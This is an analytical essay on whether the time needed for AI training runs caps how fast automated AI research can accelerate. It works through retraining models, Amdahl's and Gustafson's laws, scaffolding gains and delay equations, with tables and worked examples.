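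Companies leave some of their computing capacity unused. According to Denain and Wu, experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and people have to find the bugs. AI can recover some of that time. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two to three days. These savings run out once the chips are busy nearly all the time.

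Experiments may also require more computation over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips could develop only half as many such improvements each year as the year before. A company that doubled its chips every year could maintain its pace, but its researchers would still not get more of these improvements just by thinking faster.

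Companies can't free up much more compute for research by taking it from customers either. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If the rest all went to research, cutting off every customer would have increased research compute by less than half.

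Few public figures show how companies divide their research compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report this, and included some of Anthropic's own figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July. This gives some idea of how much compute AI-led work uses, but not of how long that work waits for chips.

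METR had much better information for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, including internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how METR treated the time that training runs take. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's conclusion is hard to reconcile with a cap as low as 2, since it also found that capabilities at Anthropic were already improving about twice as fast as before. A cap of 4 to 8 fits better, because it would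 still leave room for the pace to double again.

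## Making training runs shorter as algorithms improve

A company that finds a way to train the same model with half the computation can either train for as long as before and get a better model, or train an equally good model in half the time. Assuming that a training run takes a fixed time leaves out the second option, which would raise the cap on research speed without extra chips.

The company can also use some of the efficiency gain to shorten runs and the rest to increase their effective compute. On a fixed number of chips, a run's effective compute is proportional to algorithmic efficiency times run length. If efficiency doubles, a run about 0.7 times as long has 1.4 times the effective compute.

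In Forethought's retraining note, researcher Tom Davidson works out what this trade would mean for a software intelligence explosion. He assumes that AI already does all AI research and uses two methods to estimate how much training runs would slow the explosion. The explosion takes about 20% longer by one method and about three times as long by the other.

### Why five doublings become six

A software doubling is a twofold gain in what AI algorithms achieve with the same hardware. Davidson's rough estimate is that the pace of software progress doubles after five software doublings if training runs take no time, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. One doubling is usually not enough because, although better software makes AI researchers more productive, ideas also get harder to find.

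Training runs add a second step to the loop, and both steps must take half as long for the whole loop to go twice as fast. The company uses the first five software doublings to build better models, which double the speed of research. It uses the sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, which halves the length of the run. The pace of progress therefore doubles every six software doublings instead of every five.

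In the 15-month example, six software doublings would cut the research from 12 months to six and the run from three months to one and a half, so a generation would take 7.5 months. After 18 doublings, the company's pace would have doubled three times, which would be impossible if the run always took three months.

The extra doubling matters more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. In Davidson's most aggressive scenario, software has to double only once for the pace of progress to double, and retraining raises that to two doublings. If 10 doublings were needed without retraining, retraining would raise the total only to 11.

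A little calculus turns these counts into time. Let N be the number of software doublings that double the pace, and let D be the time one doubling would take at the initial pace. After k doublings, progress is 2^(k/N) times as fast as at the start. Adding up the time for all later doublings gives

total time = N · D / ln 2

The total time is finite despite infinitely many doublings, because the doublings keep getting quicker. Davidson counts the explosion as complete when capability in the model reaches infinity, although real AI would reach some other limit first. Changing N to N + 1 increases the total time by 20% if N is 5 and doubles it if N is 1.

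### The spreadsheet with a 100-day run

Davidson's second method uses two spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both start just after a company has trained an AI that can do all AI research, which took 10^29 arithmetic operations over 100 days. At that point, algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. In the retraining version, the company splits the computing power it used for that training run equally between looking for better algorithms and continuing to train the AI.

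At first the extra training makes little difference, because the AI has 100 days of training behind it already. But as algorithms improve, each new operation counts for more. By day 60, an operation adds three or four times as much effective training as it did at the start, yet the total has risen only from 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29. It reaches 2.5 × 10^29 on day 100 and 1.3 × 10^30 on day 200. The AI's research productivity rises in proportion, so by day 200 it is 13 times as productive as at the start. (Davidson's text gives 100 times, but his table of results gives 13.)

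In the version without retraining, each better algorithm makes the AI more productive immediately, as a better prompt or tool might. Both versions start at the same research pace, so the difference between them comes from how long better algorithms take to reach the AI. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings that double the pace (N) | First software doubling, with research labour held fixed | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
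|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take a little over three times as long in every row if the first run takes 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if the first run takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless runs have already become shorter or AI improves a lot in ways that don't need a new run.

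Three equations come close to the spreadsheet's results for N = 3. Let K be the research accumulated so far, E the efficiency of the algorithms and C the AI's total effective training. All three start at 1, and t is in days:

dK/dt = C / 60

E = K^1.5

dC/dt = E / 200

In the first equation, the original AI would take 60 days to double the accumulated research using half the chips. In the second, algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient whenever accumulated research doubles. In the third, half the chips would take 200 days to repeat the original 100-day run with the original algorithms. These equations give effective training of 1.6, 2.6 and 13 times its starting value on days 60, 100 and 200, very close to Davidson's figures. They reach infinity after 15 months, compared with Davidson's 16. Without retraining, C always equals E, and the equations reach infinity after four months, compared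 with his five.

### Why the two methods disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different cases. The 20% figure is for N = 5, and the increase from five months to 16 is for N = 3. At N = 3, the first method makes the explosion take a third longer, or about seven months in total, which is still far less than 16.

The rest depends on how long training runs are when AI takes over the research. In the first method, companies have been shortening their runs as research sped up, so by the time software progress is ten times as fast, a 100-day run takes ten days. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over suddenly, so progress is ten times as fast while the run still takes 100 days. Davidson therefore expects retraining to cause a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly.

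The three equations support this explanation. If the original run took ten days, the third equation becomes dC/dt = E / 20, and the explosion takes 5.3 months instead of four, about a third longer, as the first method predicts. The close match is partly luck, though, because the equations keep adding new training to old. Total training therefore grows without limit, and with a short enough first run, the version with retraining would even be faster.

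AI seems to be taking over research gradually, which favours the smaller estimate. But that estimate also assumes that companies shorten their training runs along the way, and in Epoch AI's data runs are getting longer. Those data end before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so companies may have started shortening their runs since then. If they haven't, the spreadsheet with the long first run is the better guide, even though it assumes a sudden jump.

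### Splitting the chips and starting from scratch

The even split between research and retraining is a simplification. Denain and Wu found that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the three equations are adjusted for different splits, the explosion takes 15 to 16 months when retraining gets anywhere from 30% to 60% of the compute. When retraining gets 10%, the explosion takes about 21 months, because the AI's own training lags far behind the algorithms it discovers. A company in this position would have good reason to move chips from research to training.

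Some of what companies count as research may be preparation for the next run. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that generating data takes about 20% of research compute. Adding that to the final runs would bring OpenAI's share to about 30%. But better training algorithms don't necessarily make data quicker to produce. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data would definitely slow an intelligence explosion, while Davidson told it that the market would find a way.

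In the spreadsheet, the company also keeps everything its AI has already learned. That is realistic for some improvements to post-training, but a new architecture usually requires training a new model from scratch. Davidson mentions that the AI researcher Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet model with this requirement, but gives no results from it.

A rough calculation with the same equations suggests that starting from scratch need not slow progress much. Suppose the company can move all its chips back and forth between research and training. It spends 90 days on research, which makes its algorithms eight times as efficient. That gain lets it train a new model with 5.7 times the effective training of the old one, in 71 days instead of the original 100.

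The new AI does the next round of research faster. If the company quadruples its accumulated research in every round, each round takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and the training runs last 71, 50, 35 and then 25 days. All the rounds together take 18 months, compared with 15 for continual retraining. This estimate leaves out failed runs and the time to test each model before using it. It also assumes that runs can keep getting shorter, which matters much more than those omissions.

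### Whether the chips can keep up

A more efficient algorithm doesn't always shorten a run in proportion to the calculation it saves. If a model learns as much from half as many training steps, the run takes half as long on the same chips. But if each step needs half as much calculation, the run may take more than half as long, because the chips still have to exchange their results after every step, and that exchange may take as long as before.

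Amdahl's law also applies within a training run. Suppose, for illustration, that calculation takes 80% of each step and communication takes 20%. Halving the calculation time would make each step 1.67 times as fast, and eliminating it would make the run only five times as fast. Companies can also speed up communication, but improvements that save the same amount of computation can save very different amounts of time.

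Buying more chips runs into the same problem, and there is also a limit on how much text a model can usefully learn from in one step. Davidson acknowledges that his argument assumes companies can spread training across enough chips, and that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if they can't. That assumption is safer for the first halving or two of training time than for runs that must keep getting shorter indefinitely.

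### What a minimum length would change

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord gives an exact condition for capability to reach infinity in a finite time when progress comes in loops. Capability must grow without limit as the loops continue, and the lengths of all the loops must add up to a finite total. If the first training run took 100 days and each later run took half as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would take 200 days in total. If the nth run instead took 100/n days (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the runs would still shrink towards zero, but their total length would have no limit.

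Ord discusses AI that keeps making its own training faster, an idea Davidson had explored with Daniel Eth. Ord expects the time per generation to reach some minimum, and thinks it plausible that growth would then settle into a very fast exponential. He suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their generations take, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning.

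Growth could be faster still. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves this for a model in which improvements help research only after a fixed delay. If the feedback is strong enough, once growth is well under way, the total number of doublings is multiplied by a fixed factor r during each delay. With r = 1.5 and a three-month delay, software that had doubled ten times would, a year later, have doubled about 50 times in total.

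A minimum might also take a long time to matter. Suppose no run can be shorter than ten days. If run length halves with every six software doublings, a company starting with 100-day runs would reach the minimum after about 20 doublings, a millionfold gain in efficiency. In the aggressive scenario, where run length halves with every two doublings, the company would reach it after a hundredfold gain, so the minimum limits the explosion more in scenarios where it is expected to be faster.

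In Burtsev's model, an improvement starts to help research after a delay. This delay limits how quickly gains compound only once research is very fast, and has little influence before then. Early on, a company therefore loses little by keeping its training runs long, but long runs hold back progress more as AI speeds up everything else.

### Whether companies would choose speed

So far, companies have mostly used better algorithms to train better models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a company satisfied with the same model could cut a 100-day run to about 33 days after one year. Instead, runs have become longer, and the extra time accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A company that shortened its runs would lose that source of growth and need more chips or better algorithms to replace it.

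Faster software progress would give companies a reason to shorten their training runs. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) point out in *The longest training run* that a company can add better chips during a run but has to settle most of its training recipe at the start, so a long run finishes with outdated algorithms. They calculated that the longest worthwhile run would be 3.6 years if only hardware improvements were considered, and 1.2 years if better algorithms were included too.

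With newer growth rates, the formula gives the 8.6-month run length mentioned earlier. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would give about one month. With the monthly doubling in Davidson's spreadsheet, it gives 42 days, so a company in that scenario would have reason to abandon 100-day runs even if it cared only about capability.

A training run half the optimal length, finishing on the same date, loses only about 18% of the effective compute, and one a quarter of the optimal length loses about 47%. A company could accept slightly worse models in order to train new ones more often.

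But there is little evidence that developers plan their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* tested the formula on 95 training runs. The chips were on average about two and a half years out of date, and longer runs didn't use less efficient hardware, which they would have if companies were trading run length against hardware efficiency. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open AI models, said advances in hardware and software were too hard to predict to plan around. The longest run lasted six months, which is consistent with most of the formula's limits but doesn't show that developers were following it.

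In a later comment on that analysis, Epoch AI said that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Automated research would add to what they lose by waiting. While a new model trains, the company's research depends on the old one. If the new model would do that research several times as fast, every extra week of training is a week it could have spent finding the next improvement. A company that mainly wants to sell its current model might still prefer the longer run, but one trying to automate its own research would have a strong reason to stop earlier.

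## Fewer training runs, and gains that come early

A company with slow training runs could do fewer of them. If better scaffolding and post-training keep improving a finished model for two years, a three-month run at the end adds little delay. Even if training runs limit progress in the long term, much of the benefit of automated research could come in the first few weeks, as fast AI researchers work through the improvements to an existing model. Both arguments depend on how much fast loops can improve one trained model.

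### When to stop and retrain

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company alternates between training runs and fast-loop work. Each run takes T months and brings a gain of P. The company then works on the finished model for τ months before starting the next run, so its average progress per month is

(P + G(1 − e^(−τ/k))) / (T + τ)

G is the most that fast loops can add to one trained model, and k is the number of months they take to deliver 63% of G. They deliver 95% in three times as long. Gains are measured in doublings of capability, so they can be added together. Post-training counts as a fast loop.

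Suppose a run takes three months and brings one doubling, while fast loops can add two more doublings with a k of three months. The company progresses fastest if it works on each model for about a month and a half and then retrains. After that point, another month of fast-loop work would bring less progress than the company's average month.

| Speed of the fast loops | Best time between runs | Doublings per month | Overall speedup |
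|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.55 months | 0.40 | 1 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.65 months | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| 100 times as fast | 0.13 months | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| Instant | 0 | 1.00 | 2.5 |

Faster loops use up the available gains sooner, so the company should retrain more often. If it always spent 12 months on fast-loop work between runs, making the loops ten times as fast would raise its progress by only about 1%, because the slower loops would already have found nearly all the gains in that time.

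The result is very different if the gains never run out. At first, the fast loops add two thirds of a doubling per month, twice what the company gets per month from a training run. If they could keep that up, the company should never retrain. Training runs would then no longer limit progress, so loops ten times as fast would make progress ten times as fast.

In an intermediate case, gains keep getting harder to find but have no ceiling. Replacing the fast-loop term with G·ln(1 + τ/k) models this slowdown while keeping the same initial pace. Loops ten times as fast then give a speedup of 2.5, and loops a hundred times as fast give a speedup of 5, with no cap. But the best time between training runs still falls, from about two months to 1.7 months and then to one month. Doing fewer runs helps only if the fast gains keep coming at close to their original pace.

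The Amdahl model also assumes that fast-loop gains carry over to the next AI model, which is optimistic. A tool that makes up for a model's poor memory helps little once a new model has a good memory. If every fast-loop gain disappeared like this, fast loops would make each model more useful while it was in use but add nothing to the long-run pace of progress. Companies can also update a model without a full training run, through distillation (training on another model's outputs), mid-training (extra training between pretraining and post-training) or continual learning (learning during use). These updates would in effect make T smaller.

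### How much scaffolding and post-training add

Early estimates suggested that a model can be improved substantially after training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement as each of several techniques, such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

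*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth. The paper also cites an estimate that reasoning models, which learn in post-training to think at length before answering, gained as much from this training as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. That equals about 20 months of growth, though these models cost much more to run.

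These figures suggest that G is at least as large as the gain from an ordinary increase in training compute. But the 2023 review includes no new experiments, and different techniques helped with different tasks, so multiplying their gains together would not give a valid total.

Newer papers, which usually call scaffolding a "harness", measure its effect directly. *How good is your harness?* separates the contributions of models and scaffolding to scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Choosing the best scaffolding raised scores about as much as choosing the best model. But a company that already uses good scaffolding can't get that gain again.

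In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the scaffolding around other models without changing their weights. Success rates rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 percentage points on average. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, gained the most, rising from 53% to 97% on a benchmark of household tasks described in text. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, gained nothing on one benchmark of varied questions but 14.5 points on another.

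The small model usually gained most, which is a reason to expect smaller gains from frontier models. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also cites a finding that the strongest models gain less from new scaffolding than mid-tier ones. In that earlier work, people or a stronger model improved the scaffolding, but a company automating research with its best model has no stronger model to use.

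Some of these gains may come from using more computation on each task, for instance by making several attempts. A company whose chips are already busy has to take that extra computation from something else. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) checks for the effect of extra computation by giving the original scaffolding the same computing budget as the improved version. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares improved scaffolding with a larger model.

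Scaffolding gains can also be narrow. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving the scaffolding around another model, LongCat-2.0, using three tasks that involved making computer systems run better. The gains carried over to a second model and to similar tasks, but not clearly to unrelated tasks. An AI company would want improvements that help with all of its research, and those may be harder to find.

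OpenAI went nearly 14 months between new base models, which is the best real example of getting by with fewer full training runs. If The Next Web is right that no release in between had a fully retrained base model, post-training and other work on existing models was enough for several releases in a row. But OpenAI eventually trained a new base model, and it did the earlier work at 2025 and early 2026 speeds. Researchers ten times as fast might have run out of worthwhile improvements to the existing models much sooner.

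### How soon the gains run out

When researchers report gains by round, the first rounds often bring the most. *Co-Harness* (2026) improved both scaffolding and weights, and accuracy rose by an average of 15 points in the first round and 5.4 in the second. If each later round also added 36% as much as the one before, the total gain would level off at about 23 points, with 20 of them coming from the first two rounds. Two rounds are too few to establish that pattern, but they fit the saturating curve in the illustration.

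On other tasks, the gains continue for longer. In *MemoHarness* (2026), the success rate on a financial analysis benchmark rose from 42.5% to 65%, peaking after eight or nine rounds of changes to the scaffolding. On a coding benchmark, the score levelled off almost immediately. The paper attributes the difference to the length of the financial tasks, whose many steps can fail in many ways that better scaffolding can fix.

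Benchmark scores make saturation look more certain than it is, since no score can exceed 100%. A fast loop might still be producing improvements that only a harder test would detect. Training speed is a better measure here because it has no obvious ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns diminished much more slowly, and each 1% of extra speed cost an estimated $2,500 in labour.

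Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing an AI agent to a robot that can reach only the lower branches of an apple tree. If a share λ of the apples is within reach and people pick none, then by the time the company has spent x on the robot it has picked

λ(1 − e^(−rx))

where r is how quickly it finds apples. This is the same curve as the fast-loop term in the illustration, with spending in place of time. A second robot of the same height would clear the lower branches sooner but leave the same apples at the top. So one agent may be as useful as one person while two agents are less useful than two people.

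Cunningham and Shetty thought that, as of March 2026, agents could improve heavily optimised algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month (they give both figures). After that, they thought, the agents needed a stronger model or better scaffolding. So new scaffolding can sometimes restart progress without a training run.

A stronger model can find much larger improvements. Anthropic gives each of its new models the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Both started from the same code, so Opus 4 had missed large speedups. Where an agent plateaus therefore depends partly on the agent, and plateaus measured with early 2026 models may be well below what current models can reach. This is also a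 reason to retrain, since a new model can find improvements that the old one missed.

### Whether small-scale findings hold up in large models

Small experiments can keep producing useful findings after scaffolding stops improving, but those findings have to work in the large model too. Researchers have often assumed that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It considered whether newer algorithms also benefit more from scale and judged the effect negligible.

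Gundlach and colleagues found otherwise when they trained small language models with and without innovations from that period. They also compared transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older architecture called the LSTM. Together, all the innovations they tested made training small models 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so many small improvements may add up to less than the product of their separate gains.

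The advantage of transformers grew with scale. At a more demanding level of performance, they were 29 times as efficient as LSTMs. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch to transformers alone. On a logarithmic scale, that switch and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

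This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out scaffolding and reinforcement learning. But its main finding is a serious problem for learning everything from small experiments, because the most valuable innovations can look modest in a small test, and some might even make a small model worse. Automated researchers could run thousands of small experiments and discard the best idea. Small tests seem more reliable for the many modest improvements, which gave much the same benefit at every scale tested.

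Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T here is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, but doubling training compute as well quadruples capability. In this case, faster research on fixed hardware would soon stop raising capability.

But companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with a fixed supply of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. This seems plausible, though we can't tell from past progress how many such algorithms exist.

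In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson considers the possibility that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, the number of software doublings that come from each doubling of accumulated research. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1. Davidson earlier estimated that the pace doubles after five software doublings, which implies an r of 1.25. Half of that is about 0.6, so progress would slow down. He agrees that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

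Anthropic's project on weaker models supervising stronger ones is a more direct test of transfer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports scores on a scale where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two people spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

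The experiment was well suited to fast loops because the strong model had only four billion weights and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The agents' best method, developed on data about which chat answers people prefer, also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. That idea had scored 0.78 in the small setting, so this was not a test of the method behind the 0.97. They suspect the signal from the large model was too weak because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two answers, and that a better way of asking might work. One failed attempt can't show that the finding is useless at scale, but it does show that a company can't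 count a gain from a small experiment as a gain in its large model until someone has done the work of transferring it.

### An early burst under a capped rate

Gains from fast loops can arrive very quickly, even if they later run out. Suppose the fast loops in the illustration become ten times as fast on the day the company finishes training a model. Over the next 20 days they add 1.8 doublings, compared with 0.4 at the old speed. At its old average pace, the company would have needed four and a half months to add 1.8 doublings. It then starts a three-month training run, and over many such cycles its average pace is only 1.9 times what it was before.

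People responsible for safety have to prepare for the burst as well as the average. A test on the day training finishes could badly underestimate what the model will be able to do three weeks later. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many people outside the original developer could build such enhancements, which makes the enhancements hard to govern. If a burst makes AI better at research, that AI could help the company design a better next model, so some of the benefit might outlast the burst.

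Davidson's retraining note for Forethought allows for a very fast takeoff driven by post-training and more efficient ways of running models. But his scenario of a five-month explosion without retraining sets no limit on these gains. If they saturate, as scaffolding gains seem to, progress would start just as fast but then level off.

Lower running costs let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can look for further savings and better training algorithms. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this extra loop could push AI progress into self-sustaining acceleration even if the main loop were too weak to do so on its own. They think the extra loop is currently weak, because the agents in the NanoGPT experiment gained little from additional spending.

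The size of a burst also depends on how suddenly the faster researchers arrive. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to bring a one-time jump, but overall progress to look fairly smooth, because companies release models often, keep improving their scaffolding, and use AI to help people as well as to work alone. Human discoveries can also open up new improvements for agents to find. A company that has used AI agents throughout has already collected many of the easy gains, so its next burst will come mostly from improvements that a stronger model can find and the last one couldn't.

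## Overlapping and parallel training runs

A company can start a new training run before the last one finishes. For example, if each run takes three months and the company has enough compute for three at once, it can start one every month. It then completes three times as many runs as it would one at a time, but it still has to wait three months to see how a new idea performs in a full run.

### A new model every month

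Latency is the time one item takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of items finished per month. If a company starts a three-month training run on the first day of every month, its throughput rises from one model every three months to one a month, but its latency is still three months. A model that finishes on 1 April uses a recipe that researchers settled by 1 January, so it includes nothing they have learned since.

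Overlap does get new ideas into a model a little sooner. If three-month runs go back to back, the next run starts an average of 1.5 months after an idea is ready and finishes 4.5 months after. If a new run starts every month, those averages fall to half a month and 3.5 months.

Overlap does less for the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. The January run produces a model in April. That model can help with the run that starts in April, which produces another model in July. By the following January, this chain has gone through four runs, exactly as many as with back-to-back training. The runs that start in February and March begin two more chains, and all three can share ideas, but no chain moves any faster. (Researchers could speed them up somewhat by using partly trained models before a run ends.)

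### Dividing the chips

Starting a run every month also requires enough chips. In the earlier illustration, a three-month run that uses 10% of a year's research compute occupies 40% of the research chips while it lasts. Two such runs at once would occupy 80% and leave little for experiments, and three would need 120%.

The company could divide its chips among three smaller runs, each with a third of the computation. But it could also train a model with that much computation every month by giving all its chips to one month-long run at a time. The table compares these schedules by the effective compute of the company's newest model halfway to the next release, as a percentage of what a full three-month run with the latest algorithms would have. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

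| Schedule | Recipe's age at that point | Effective compute at the usual pace | Effective compute if algorithms improve 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-month run at a time | 4.5 months | 66% | 1.6% |
| Three overlapping three-month runs | 3.5 months | 24% | 1.4% |
| One one-month run at a time | 1.5 months | 29% | 8.4% |

At the usual pace, the company does best with long runs on all its chips, because losing two thirds of the computation does much more harm than using an old recipe. If algorithms improve ten times as fast, a recipe that is a few months old is badly out of date, and short runs do much better. Overlapping runs come last in both columns. They would beat back-to-back three-month runs only if algorithms improved more than 12 times as fast as usual, and even then one-month runs would be better.

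Overlapping full-length runs makes sense mainly when a single run can't make good use of all the chips. Suppose communication between chips prevents a run from using more than a third of them. The other two thirds can then train two more models at full size, and the company gives up only the experiments it could have run on those chips. Overlap is therefore most useful once a company can't make its runs any shorter.

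Companies already train several large models at once. The technology blog alby13 (2026) lists seven that Elon Musk said xAI was training in one data centre in April 2026. One was for images and video, and six were versions of the language model Grok: two with 1 trillion weights, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. Two months later, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that a version of Grok with 1.5 trillion weights had finished training.

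If the six Groks all train on the same amount of text, and computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, the largest takes just under half of their combined computation. Dropping the other five would at best cut its training time by about half. The four smallest together take 24% of the total, or less than 5% if larger models get proportionally more text. Small runs alongside a large one therefore add little computation. They also let researchers compare recipes on models much closer to full size than their usual experiments, which makes the results more likely to hold at full size. Starting a run of the largest size every month would take far more computation.

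### Doing more in the same time

A company can also accept that new models will arrive slowly and put more research into each one. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories made a similar argument against Amdahl's pessimism in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). He reported that a machine with 1,024 processors had achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three engineering simulations. Serial steps made up 0.4% to 0.8% of the work, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

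The difference came from the size of the simulations. Gustafson pointed out that people with a more powerful computer rarely use it to run the same problem faster. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and the job takes about as long as before. In the Sandia simulations, the parallel work grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of processors, while serial steps such as loading the program took no longer. The resulting formula, which Gustafson credits to a colleague, E. Barsis, is

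scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) · N

where N is the number of processors and s′ is the share of the time on the parallel machine that goes to serial steps.

Suppose the company in the 15-month example makes its researchers ten times as fast but still gives them 12 months per generation. Each new model then benefits from ten times as much research. With an s′ of 20% and an N of 10, the formula gives a speedup of 8.2, compared with 3.6 under Amdahl's law. With researchers a hundred times as fast, the formula gives 80, and the speedup has no cap as N increases.

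The two formulas are consistent. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that they are identical and that the long dispute between their supporters came from misunderstanding them. In the example, ten times as much research would take 120 months at the old speed, and the training run would take another three. The run is 2.4% of those 123 months, and Amdahl's formula with a serial share of 2.4% also gives a speedup of 8.2.

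But 8.2 times as much work may not bring 8.2 times as much progress. If researchers try their best ideas first, the tenth year's worth of research on a model will be less useful than the first. The company could compromise by doing three times as much research for each model. That would take 3.6 months, so a generation, including the training run, would take 6.6 months instead of 15.

Gustafson's users also had more processors for their larger problems, while faster AI researchers would still have to share the company's existing chips.

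### What a delay does to a feedback loop

A company that trains more models, or puts more research into each one, still has to wait for a run to finish before that model can help with research. A simple equation illustrates the effect of this delay. Let x be the level of software, meaning what AI algorithms achieve on fixed hardware. Suppose that runs start continuously and each takes τ years, so the newest model contains the software of τ years ago. If software improves at a rate proportional to the quality of that model, then

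x′(t) = a · x(t − τ)

where x′ is the rate of improvement and a is the speed of research with a model of a given quality.

If the delay is three months, a is 40 per year and software starts at 1, software rises steadily to 11 over the first three months because researchers have only the old model. Models that contain those improvements then begin to arrive. Software reaches 71 after six months, 398 after nine months and 2,241 after a year. From then on, it grows about 5.7-fold every three months.

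This is exponential growth at a rate λ that satisfies λ = a · e^(−λτ). The solution is

λ = W(aτ) / τ

W is the Lambert function, and W(y) is the number x for which x times e^x equals y. For example, W(10) is about 1.75, because 1.75 times e^1.75 is about 10. For large inputs, W grows about as slowly as a logarithm.

| Research speed a, per year | Software doubles without a delay in | λ with a three-month delay, per year | Software doubles with the delay in |
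|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 days | 2.3 | 112 days |
| 40 | 6 days | 7.0 | 36 days |
| 400 | 15 hours | 13.5 | 19 days |

Making research a hundred times as fast raises the growth rate λ only sixfold, because the faster software improves, the more outdated each model is by the time its training ends. When a is 400, the latest algorithms are about 30 times as good as the ones in the newest model. But the delay doesn't cap λ, which keeps rising as research speeds up.

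Shortening the delay helps more than speeding up research by the same factor. If a is 40, doubling the research speed raises λ from 7.0 to 8.8, while halving the delay raises it to 10.6.

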